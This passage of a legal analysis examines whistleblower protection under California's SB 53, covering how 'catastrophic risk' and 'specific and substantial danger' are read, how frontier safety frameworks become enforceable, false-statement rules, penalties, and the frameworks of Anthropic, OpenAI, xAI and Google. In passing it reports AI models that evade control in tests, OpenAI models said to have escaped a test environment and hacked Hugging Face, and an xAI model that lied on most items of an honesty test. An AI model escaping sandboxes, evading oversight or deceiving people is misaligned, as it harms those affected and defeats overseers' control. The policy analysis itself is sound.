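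The company cannot rely on a competitor's chatbot as the public source, because that is also a foundation model. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) copies much of California's definition but allows the information to come from any source other than "the foundation model", so a company in Connecticut could argue that a rival's model already gives the same answer.

California also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Luskin compares this with nuclear tests in Nevada, which were lawful but still harmed people's health. The San Francisco Public Press traces the exclusion to the amendments of 5 September 2025. It warns that whistleblowers would be unprotected if a federal agency accidentally killed people with an out-of-control AI system, and notes that the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI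 in July 2025.

The exclusion may be narrower than these critics fear. It covers a risk from the government's activity, so an engineer who finds that a model evades control in the developer's own tests can report the risk from the developer's activity, even if the government is a customer. If the danger arises only from how a federal agency uses the model, she probably cannot report it under section 1107.1 unless the use is unlawful, and she may have no way to know whether it is. Under a separate provision, the whole Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

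The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. This adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. Connecticut's version applies if the model did not "materially increase" the risk, which could make a practical difference. A model that writes an essential part of a malicious program has contributed to the harm, but it may not have increased the risk if the attacker could easily have obtained that part elsewhere.

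### Foundation models and frontier models

On catastrophic risk, the Business and Professions Code refers to frontier models, while the Labor Code refers to foundation models. The codes differ in the same way on critical safety incidents. The employer must be a frontier developer under either code, but an employee can make a danger report about a model that is not a frontier model.

A large developer usually has many smaller models. Suppose a company trains a frontier model and also releases a smaller one, well below the compute threshold, that gives expert-level help with pathogens. The company's framework has to cover only its frontier models, and the Act requires no transparency report for the smaller one. A covered employee would probably have no violation to report but could still report the danger.

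Section 1107 may cover dangers from another company's model, because it refers to a frontier developer's "use" or "storage" of a foundation model and does not require the developer to have trained it. For example, if a developer gives a competitor's freely available model control of its laboratory equipment, the resulting danger could qualify.

A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a program that only designs proteins probably doesn't qualify, even if it could help someone make a toxin.

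### What "specific and substantial danger" adds

An employee who has established a catastrophic risk must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The closest guide is the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects most federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Courts have interpreted that phrase in disputes between employees and government agencies, most usefully in the case of Teresa Chambers.

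Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police. In 2003, she told a Washington Post reporter that her force was short of staff and that this put the public at risk, and the Department of the Interior dismissed her the following year. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, upheld the dismissal. It reasoned that she had expressed a policy disagreement on which reasonable people could differ. In the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the majority held that the Board had used a test meant for reports of gross mismanagement. An employee can disagree with a policy and also disclose a danger that results from it. The court named three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific:

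- **Likelihood.** An employee has no protection if the harm could happen only under speculative or improbable conditions.
- **Timing.** A harm that is likely soon supports protection much more than one likely only in the distant future.
- **Nature of the harm.** This means its potential consequences.

Likelihood and timing affect whether the danger is specific, and the nature of the harm affects whether it is substantial.

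When the case returned to the Federal Circuit, *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) applied the factors to individual remarks. Chambers had said that accidents had increased on a parkway often patrolled by two officers instead of the recommended four. The court held that this disclosed a substantial and specific danger, because she had identified the harm and its cause, and the harm had already occurred. Her remark that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year's budget was unprotected, because it disclosed no danger. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the department to cancel her removal.

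Under SB 53, the word "substantial" can add little, because a catastrophic risk already involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Federal employees can be protected for reporting dangers on a smaller scale. In a case about threats by hospital patients, the Merit Systems Protection Board found the prospect of bodily injury to staff serious enough to qualify.

The word "specific" could matter much more. If a California court adopted the federal factors, it would have to consider how probable the harm is, a question that the definition of catastrophic risk leaves open. The company in the earlier example would argue that an attack with a 2 per cent chance of happening is improbable. The researcher could point to the Senate's 1978 report on the federal protections, which the Federal Circuit quoted in 2008. The report gave the example of a nuclear engineer who alleges that a reactor's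 cooling system is inadequate, and treated the allegation as protected. An inadequate cooling system may never cause a disaster, but the defect exists now and the engineer can describe it. Similarly, the researcher can identify a model, a test result and a missing safeguard.

Timing would be a greater obstacle for some AI researchers. The Federal Circuit has held that the mere possibility of a future danger is not enough. A warning that a model the company plans to train next year could learn to escape control would probably fail that test, but a report that a model due for release next week has already evaded its controls would have a good chance of passing.

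The older cases that the Federal Circuit listed in 2010 suggest what a good report looks like. In one, the law protected a designer of body armour who complained that real mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for. His complaint resembles that of an AI engineer whose company tells her to build safeguards against simple attacks when its own testers have already broken them with harder ones. In another, an employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a plan to put people without the right training in charge of safety. No accident had happened, but he had described the risks in enough detail for his case to proceed. An AI employee who reports only that the company has halved the safety team's budget is in much the same position as Chambers was with her disclosure about the $8 million. She needs to explain which tests the company will no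 longer run and what could happen as a result.

A California court does not have to follow the Federal Circuit, which was interpreting a federal statute for government employees. It would probably take the federal cases seriously, because the Legislature chose nearly the same phrase. It would also have to follow section 5 of the Act, which instructs courts to construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. One reasonable result would be to require a danger that the employee can describe concretely, without setting a minimum probability. Requiring that the harm be likely would exclude many reports of rare but enormous harms, which are the main subject of the Act.

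### How other laws describe the danger

| Law | Danger an employee may report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| SB 1047 | Unreasonable risk of "critical harm" | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| New York Labor Law section 740 | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force before SB 53 |
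| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Specific and substantial danger due to a catastrophic risk | Frontier provisions in force since 1 October 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Substantial public safety threats", in its sponsors' summary | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or comparably grave harm. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstates the bill's scope when it says the bill protected reports of any risk of serious harm. The bill was still broader than SB 53 in some respects, since it set no exact number of deaths and included a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as well as a single one.

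Section 740 of New York's Labor Law sets no minimum number of casualties and doesn't limit protection to dangers from listed kinds of model conduct. LawAI says that it covers significant harm to even one person. Several of the people whom SB 53 leaves unprotected could therefore report the danger with legal protection if they worked in New York, including the researcher who expects 40 deaths and the one who foresees the fatal drug doses. New York passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, and according to the San Francisco Public Press the state will rely on section 740 to protect AI employees who report dangers.

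Connecticut and Illinois have followed California. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) compares Connecticut's protection for employees who report catastrophic risk to SB 53's, and the Connecticut law's wording on danger, as quoted by another firm, Ogletree Deakins, is almost identical to California's. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same casualty and damage figures, the same three kinds of conduct and the same exclusions as California's definition of catastrophic risk, but refers to frontier models. The Illinois Senate Democrats' reference to substantial threats does not make clear whether danger reports depend on that definition. If they do, the law would not protect an employee who reported a danger from a smaller model. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, notes that the law also protects good-faith reports of violations.

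### Whether the threshold is too high

One argument for a high threshold is that the Legislature wanted to learn of serious risks from the most advanced systems, and other regulators handle ordinary product failures. Another is that the threshold matches the one in the developers' duties. A large developer has to assess catastrophic risk under its framework, so its staff should already know the term and may be able to rely on the company's own estimates. A fixed figure also partly addresses Sunny Gandhi's concern about misuse, because it helps to separate a catastrophic danger from an ordinary dispute about product quality.

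Critics object that an employee has to decide whether to speak before any court can tell her whether the law protects her. LawAI calls catastrophic risk a difficult standard to calculate and expects it to discourage whistleblowers, particularly because AI risks are new and uncertain. Luskin finds the standard arbitrary and points out that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law, sets no monetary threshold for protection against retaliation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause so much damage.

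Rosenberg overstates what the employee must prove, since a reasonable but mistaken estimate can be enough. Her criticism is stronger for dangers whose scale is hard to estimate. An employee who reports that a model gives help with a contagious pathogen hardly needs to estimate the number of injuries, because an outbreak could easily injure more than 50 people. But an employee who reports a possible cyberattack on a payment network may be unable to tell whether the damage would be $200 million or $2 billion.

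The advantage of a shared definition is also smaller than it seems. The Act requires companies to disclose and manage catastrophic risks, and a high threshold limits the cost of doing so. The whistleblower protection merely lets an employee report a danger to the authorities or a manager without losing her job. The Legislature could have kept the high threshold for companies and used New York's wording for employees. That would have led to more mistaken or trivial reports, but New York's requirement of a substantial and specific danger would still exclude general complaints.

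### Whether the protection was new

Some laws protected reports of lawful dangers before SB 53, including the federal law that Chambers relied on and New York's section 740. The San Francisco Public Press also cites federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and a California law that protects health care workers and patients who report unsafe conditions. Senator Wiener told the newspaper that SB 53 protected reports of a safety practice that might not violate the law "for the first time that I'm aware of", which is wrong as a general claim. His own SB 1047 would have protected such reports by AI employees if Newsom had signed it.

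Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code requires a suspected violation of law. SB 53 appears to be the first statute written for AI developers without that requirement, though a claim that it is the first in any field would be harder to defend. Connecticut's version came into force nine months after SB 53.

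## How a published safety framework becomes a rule that can be reported

A large frontier developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. An employee can report such a violation without showing that anyone is in danger.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the July analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the Joint California Policy Working Group's observation that a company could clearly pose a risk by releasing a model without following its own safety policy, yet break no existing law. The group suggested protecting reports about a broader range of conduct. SB 53 does this and also makes it illegal for a company to depart from its framework.

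### From the framework to a protected report

The legal argument runs as follows:

1. Section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework.
2. A large frontier developer that departs from its framework therefore violates chapter 25.1 of that code, which contains the section.
3. Section 1107.1(a)(2) of the Labor Code protects a covered employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of chapter 25.1.
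4. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any employee who reports what he has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a state statute, and chapter 25.1 is a state statute.
5. Under section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code, the Attorney General may seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing whether every new version of a model can help with biological weapons. The company releases a minor update without the test, and the update turns out to be harmless. An evaluation researcher who noticed the omission may report it to the Attorney General under section 1107.1. A recruiter who saw the email cancelling the test may report it under section 1102.5. Neither has to claim that the model is dangerous, because the violation was skipping the test.

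*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for laboratory staff, also describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding and includes violations of a published safety policy among the things that all California-based employees may report. Neither Labor Code section it cites mentions where the employee must work, but as California statutes they might not protect employees in London or New York.

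The steps about the Labor Code are fairly secure. Most disputes will be about what the framework includes and whether the company followed it.

### What a framework must address

Under section 22757.12(a), the framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. Incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.
2. Defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.
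3. Applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.
5. Using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards.
6. Revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how the company decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report.
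7. Securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Maintaining internal governance that ensures the company carries out these processes.
10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The Act lists the topics a framework must cover but does not set a capability threshold, a number of tests or a level of security. A company violates the Act if it omits a topic, which anyone can see by reading its framework, but it may comply fully even if it addresses a topic with a weak safeguard.

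The same conduct can therefore be illegal at one company and legal at another. Imagine that developers A, B and C each release a model that no outsider has tested. A's framework commits it to independent testing before every release. B's framework calls for independent testing only when B's own results are unclear, and they were clear. C states in its framework that it relies on its own staff for testing. Only A has violated the Act, even though its policy was the most cautious.

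Companies therefore have a reason to promise little. The version the committee approved in July 2025 would have given them less room to do so, because it required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail", including what they would do when a model reached each threshold and whether they could promptly shut down the models they controlled. Between July and September, legislators made the duty to follow a framework explicit, but the final Act requires companies only to describe how they approach each matter.

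Section 22757.11(g) defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a company cannot satisfy the Act with a page of general principles. An employee could report that a company whose document contains no protocols has failed to publish a framework.

### Whether a description creates a commitment

A company might accept all this but argue that it cannot break its framework, because the Act requires it to *describe* its approach, and a description can be inaccurate but cannot be disobeyed. On this view, a sentence such as "our security team reviews access to model weights every month" describes the company's current practice but does not commit it to continuing.

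The rest of the Act makes this argument hard to sustain. The definition of a framework refers to protocols, which are procedures for people to follow. The duty to comply would have no effect if a framework contained nothing to comply with. Section 22757.12(c)(2)(D) requires a large developer to summarise the steps it has taken "to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework", which implies that frameworks contain requirements. Section 22757.15 also penalises a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, as a separate violation from publishing a defective document.

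The better reading is that a company must keep following the practices its framework describes until it changes the framework. If the framework says the security team conducts monthly reviews and the team stops, the company has departed from its framework, even if the sentence does not use "will" or "must". But some sentences in a framework do not describe a practice. A statement that biological weapons are the most urgent risk, for example, is an opinion, which a company cannot breach. Other sentences are too vague for anyone to establish a breach, and an employee who relies on one takes a greater risk.

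Even if a court accepted the company's argument, the employee might still have a violation to report. The Act separately forbids false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and a company may be making one if it keeps publishing a description of monthly reviews after they have stopped.

### When legislators added the duty to comply

Legislators probably added the words "comply with" to the bill on 2 or 5 September 2025, in the same round of amendments that removed the independent audits and the protection for contractors. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a page that tracks the bill, lists four Assembly versions, dated 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September 2025. The 8 July version instead required a developer to write, implement and publish a safety protocol. The committee proposed extensive amendments on 16 July but did not change that phrase. When the Assembly Committee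 on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the 5 September version, its list of the bill's provisions included the duty to comply.

That round left little time to discuss individual words. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows that the committee reheard the bill on 11 September because the Assembly had substantially amended it. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed two witnesses on each side, two minutes each.

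Legislators and sponsors seem to have believed earlier that the bill would bind companies to their protocols. In July, Bauer-Kahan said that developers would publish their protocols "and then they will have to follow them", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The bill's sponsors wrote that it required developers to "write, publish, and follow" their protocols, and a press release on Senator Wiener's Senate website claimed that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". The July amendments would have required auditors to assess whether each company had substantially complied with its protocol, which assumes a duty to comply. The word "implement" may have been enough to create that duty, but the September wording removes most of the doubt.

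The Legislative Counsel's digest, the official summary at the head of the Act, still omits the words "comply with." It describes a duty to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, so someone who read just the digest could mistake SB 53 for a law that only requires disclosure. The digest would be weak evidence of what legislators intended if a company cited it, because it is not part of the law and both the duty and the penalty in the enacted text refer to compliance.

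### Company policies outside the framework

A developer may have many safety rules that are not in its framework, such as launch checklists, security manuals and promises in blog posts. The Act requires it to comply only with the framework. If an internal manual requires two people to approve each dangerous-capability test and a manager approves one alone, the company has broken its own rule but has not violated SB 53.

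A framework that commits staff to following the company's security manual arguably makes the manual's rules part of the company's protocols, but merely mentioning the manual as further reading does not. An employee should therefore check whether the framework relies on a rule in the manual before reporting a breach of that rule as a violation.

A framework may also include commitments that the company has redacted from the public version. The duty to comply covers the whole framework, so a company that breaks a redacted commitment violates the Act even though no outsider could know it. The company must keep the unredacted text, which the Attorney General can compare with the employee's account.

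Conversely, some of what a company publishes as its framework may fall outside the legal definition. Kodama and Chen explain that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, covers harmful manipulation, which is not among the risks listed in SB 53. A company might publish one document to satisfy both the Code and SB 53, then ignore its chapter on manipulation. It could argue that the chapter is not part of a framework under California law because it does not concern catastrophic risk. An employee could reply that the Act penalises a company for breaking "its own" framework and that the company chose what to put in it. The company has the stronger argument, since the statutory definition determines what "framework" means.

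SB 53 requires a framework that applies to a company's frontier models, so a commitment in the same document about a model below the compute threshold may not bind the company.

SB 53 can also turn a federal incident-reporting standard into a rule whose violations employees can report. Section 22757.13 allows OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates chapter 25.1, even if the standard comes from guidance that is not otherwise binding.

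### When the company amends the text

A company may change its framework at any time, but section 22757.12(b) requires it to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one, and nobody outside the company has to approve it.

A company has 30 days to publish a revision to its framework and can act on the revision in the meantime. Suppose a company's framework requires four weeks of outside testing before a release. On 1 March its managers adopt a written revision that reduces this to two weeks. They release a model on 10 March after two weeks of testing, and publish the revision on 31 March. Until then, the framework on the company's website still requires four weeks.

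The employee could argue that section 22757.12(a) requires a company to publish and comply with the same framework, so the published text is binding until the company publishes a replacement. The company would answer that the 30-day allowance lets a change take effect before the public sees it. The company's reading is probably correct, because the allowance would have little use if the old text remained binding until publication. But an employee who had seen only the published framework could still have reasonable cause to believe that the release violated it.

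The company's position is much weaker if its managers cut the testing first and wrote the revision afterwards. A framework consists of *documented* protocols, so an unrecorded decision to skip a test does not amend it. The company violated the framework on the day of the release, and the later revision does not undo that. The July version of the bill would have given a company 30 days to cure a first minor violation committed unknowingly, but the final Act has no such provision.

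The framework may restrict how the company can change it, because updating is one of the ten matters a framework must address. If it requires the board to approve any revision and the chief executive approves one alone, that revision departs from the framework. An employee who knows how the decision was made may be the only person able to report this.

The Act sets no standard for the justification, so a company could probably satisfy the requirement by writing that competitors test for only two weeks. But if the company wrote that two weeks of testing detects as many dangers as four, when its own researchers had found that it detects fewer, the justification would be a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

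A company's power to amend its safety framework greatly limits the duty to comply with it. The company can abandon almost any commitment if it does so in writing before it acts, follows its own procedure, and publishes an honest explanation. It therefore breaches the duty mainly by departing from its commitments without admitting it.

### False statements as a separate violation

Section 22757.12(e) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their safety frameworks. An employee can report such a statement even if the company has not broken any commitment.

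| What a large developer does | Breach of its framework | Forbidden statement |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a promised test and makes no statement about it | Yes | Probably not |
| Skips a promised test and announces that it followed its framework | Yes | Yes, unless the exception applies |
| Promises no test, runs none, and announces that the model passed one | No | Yes, unless the exception applies |
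| Runs a promised test, overlooks a subtle error, and publishes the wrong result | Depends on what it promised | No, if it acted in good faith and reasonably |

For each new model, a large developer must publish a transparency report covering its risk assessments and the other steps it took to meet its framework's requirements. A developer that skipped a step must therefore admit it, omit it from the report and risk misleading the public, or lie.

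The ban on materially false or misleading statements does not mention publication, so it may also cover a presentation to investors, a letter to a legislator or an answer to a journalist. A false statement about a trivial matter, such as the date of a meeting, would not be material. A literally true statement can still mislead. If a company announces that independent experts examined its model but omits that they had access for only an afternoon, an employee could reasonably regard the announcement as misleading.

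The exception for honest mistakes, which legislators added after the July hearing, applies only if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes the company has followed its framework, but has never asked the people responsible, may meet the good-faith condition but not the reasonableness condition.

The Act does not specify whose good faith counts when several people contribute to a statement. Suppose a safety manager falsely tells the communications team that all the tests are complete, and the team publishes this in good faith. The company might claim the exception because the team believed the statement. The employee could answer that the company made the statement through a manager who knew it was false. The employee's argument is more convincing, because a company could otherwise avoid the ban by keeping its spokespeople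 ignorant.

A company may also discover after publication that an honest statement was wrong. The Act does not expressly require a correction, but the company can no longer rely on good faith if it repeats the statement. An employee who reports the repeated statement should keep evidence of when the company learned of the error.

For some employees, a false statement is easier to prove than a breach of the framework. Proving a breach may require arguing about what a vague commitment means, while a false statement may be evident from two documents, such as a system card that describes a test and an internal message that cancels it.

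### Penalties, and violations without one

Section 22757.15 sets a penalty for a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document in compliant form, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and the maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of the combined annual revenue of any such developer and its affiliates.

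The final Act is more lenient than the July version in some respects, but it allows larger penalties for some violations. The July version's $10 million maximum applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The limit for an unknowing violation without such a risk was $10,000. The final Act sets a limit of $1 million for both, and the Attorney General does not have to prove that the company knew it was breaking its framework. A company that forgets to run a promised test could therefore owe more than it would have under the July version.

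The Act does not define what counts as a single violation. If a company omits the same promised test from four releases, the Attorney General could reasonably count four violations. If it neglects a promised security measure for a year, the number of violations is much less clear.

The Act also does not expressly authorise the Attorney General to ask a court to stop a release. SB 1047 would have allowed injunctions. An employee who reports that her company is about to deploy a model in breach of its framework may therefore prompt an investigation and a fine, but she cannot count on SB 53 to delay the release.

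Some violations carry no penalty even for a large developer. A developer breaks the Act if it fails to review its framework annually or destroys the unredacted text before five years have passed, but section 22757.15 does not list either failure as grounds for a penalty. The developer would owe one only if the failure also breached a listed duty, for instance because its framework promised an annual review. Employees may still report these violations, because section 1107.1(a)(2) covers any violation of the chapter.

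SB 53 does not require a smaller frontier developer to have a safety framework, so the developer does not violate the Act by ignoring a voluntary safety policy. If it falsely claims to have followed the policy, it may have made a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk, which is a violation. A covered employee may report the false claim to the Attorney General, who cannot seek to fine the developer under the Act but may pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or a state agency.

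The Act's revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. An employee who sees the company break its voluntary policy in December 2026 has no framework violation to report. The same conduct in January could violate the Act if the company has adopted that policy as its framework. The Act provides no transition period, so the company would violate it by having no framework in January.

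### Whether anyone checks compliance

SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks but does not require any public body to check routinely whether they do. OES receives incident reports and summaries of risk from companies' internal use of their models, and companies don't have to show in either whether they ran the tests they promised. Outsiders can compare published documents, as critics did in the dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, but they cannot see what the company left out.

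In September 2025, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have helped to remedy this. Each large developer would have had to hire an auditor every year and give the auditor access to the materials it needed. The auditor would have reported any substantial noncompliance with the safety protocol and any passage too unclear to judge, then sent a summary to the Attorney General. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It had delayed the requirement until 2030 because critics doubted that there were enough qualified auditors.

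The Attorney General's resources are limited too. The Senate floor analysis of September 2025 cites an estimate that the state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, would need eight staff and about $2 million a year to implement the bill. The department reported that it could do so only with additional funding. The estimate included reviewing incident reports, which the final Act assigned to OES, so enforcement alone may cost less.

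In August 2026, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to strengthen it. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. A month earlier, OpenAI had learned that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

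Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that such rules could protect established companies by raising costs for smaller rivals, but he accepted that the rules might still be necessary. Legislators could largely avoid this problem by applying the new duties only to large frontier developers, as they did with the framework requirement.

OpenAI's proposal would mainly address the freedom that SB 53 gives companies to choose weak safeguards. It would do less about verification, because the developer would still monitor its own models. It could still help with verification indirectly, since monitoring leaves records that an employee could cite and the Attorney General could request.

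Two auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law in September 2026. In July 2025, the committee had mentioned AB 1405 among the measures that would require AI audits or set up a system for them. Such laws answer the objection only if they require frontier developers to let outsiders check their compliance with their frameworks. Standards for auditors would ease the shortage that worried the committee, but a company could still avoid scrutiny if it did not have to hire an auditor. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report, concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

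Without routine checks, employees' reports matter more, but they are a poor substitute for an audit. An auditor would compare every commitment with the company's records, whereas an employee sees only her own part of the work and may not know what the framework promises about it. She also risks her career by reporting, even with legal protection. However, she may learn of something the company would hide from an auditor, such as an instruction to rewrite a test result.

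Companies can add reportable duties through their own safety frameworks. A framework must describe how the company uses third parties and how its governance ensures that it follows its own processes. If a company commits in its framework to an annual outside audit, cancelling the audit is a violation that any employee may report.

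## Which framework commitments are definite enough to break

The duty to comply covers only a company's frontier AI framework, and OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a second safety policy outside it. Within a framework, the wording of a promise determines how easily an employee can show that the company broke it.

### Which document the Act enforces

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said would serve as its framework under the Act. It covers cyber offence, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic's later overview of its commitments adds harmful manipulation.

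Anthropic's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023 and remains voluntary. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is still separate from the company's compliance frameworks. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and that the compliance frameworks deal with definitions like California's.

OpenAI made a similar division on 28 May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself as the company's "Frontier AI Framework" under the Act. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond current legal requirements. The new framework applies the "relevant parts" of the older one, so an employee needs to check which promises OpenAI carried over. Breaking a promise that appears only in the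 Preparedness Framework probably does not violate the duty to comply.

This may have changed what OpenAI's employees can report. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was about safeguards in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied with the Act. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's SB 53 framework at the time, employees could have reported some broken promises in February that they may no longer be able to report since May.

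The position is less clear at the other three companies. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, xAI has a Risk Management Framework, and Meta has published a framework too, but none is known to have a separate document for California. An employee could argue that if a large frontier developer has published only one set of protocols for catastrophic risk, that must be its SB 53 framework. To deny this, the company would have to point to another document or admit that it had published no SB 53 framework, which is a violation. The argument works at xAI only if the company meets the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer.

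The ban on false statements still applies to what a company tells the public about a voluntary policy, so an Anthropic employee might be able to report a knowingly false claim that the company had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Three kinds of clause

Some clauses are fixed promises, which commit the company to an act or a test result that an employee can check as a yes-or-no question. Others are delegated decisions, which leave the outcome to a person or body inside the company. The rest are statements of intent, which describe what the company hopes or tries to do.

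Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains fixed promises, delegated decisions and statements of intent. Anthropic makes a fixed promise to publish a Risk Report, its assessment of the overall danger from its models, every three to six months, and another to share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. The policy delegates "the ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic also says it will "strive to advance" its safety recommendations for the whole industry, which is a statement of intent.

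The framework that xAI published in August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent on the test.

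SB 53 was not yet in force. If the same thing happened today, and xAI was a large frontier developer with that clause in its framework, the employee would need evidence of these facts:

1. The clause was in force on the day of the release.
2. It applied to this model.
3. The model's score was above 50 per cent.
4. The company released the model anyway.

The employee might need no evidence beyond the framework and the published test results. The dispute would probably be over whether the clause applied. According to Gallagher, xAI said the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. If the clause contained no exception for coding models, the employee would have the better argument, because xAI could have written one.

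A fixed promise also protects the company. Gallagher reports that xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent. She calls this an honesty rate, but it is below the threshold only if it measures how often the model lies. On that reading, an employee might be alarmed that the model lies almost half the time, but releasing it would not break this promise.

**A delegated decision.** Suppose a large frontier developer's framework contained Anthropic's procedure for approving a Risk Report. Staff send the report, with colleagues' criticisms, to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models.

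An employee who thinks the executives approved a bad assessment has no breach to report, because the framework leaves that judgement to the executives. She would need to show that the company departed from the procedure, for example because the chief executive approved the report alone, somebody withheld the criticisms, or the executives relied on the comparison with competitors without asking the board. Minutes, emails and approval records would be better evidence of this than test results.

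A commitment with a fixed deadline can still depend on the company's own judgment. Anthropic commits to publish an analysis "within 30 days of determining" that a model in internal use poses certain risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed in public. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination. A researcher's proof that the model is far more dangerous therefore doesn't show a missed deadline, though minutes of a meeting where managers reached that conclusion might.

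Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving its safeguards, and the company describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Missing a goal would not be a breach even if the roadmap were part of an SB 53 framework. An employee would have to show that the stated intention was false. For example, if managers had cancelled a security project in March and the company was still telling the public in June that it was working to complete it, she could report a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. She would need evidence of the managers' decision, and the discrepancy between that decision and the public statement would have to be material.

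Some clauses do not fit neatly into any of these kinds. Gallagher quotes Google's commitment to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The commitment is worded as a fixed promise but does not specify how large an increase is material or who decides.

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google answered that the mode ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied. It later said that additional evaluations had confirmed that the launch was safe. Gallagher suspects that the update ran on a new model, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later.

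The increase looks material, although one reasoning test does not measure dangerous capabilities. But the clause, as Gallagher quotes it, requires evaluations and does not mention publishing them, so Google complied with it if it ran the evaluations when its framework required. Outsiders cannot check this, but an employee who worked on the evaluations would know when they took place.

### Deploying a model that crosses a threshold

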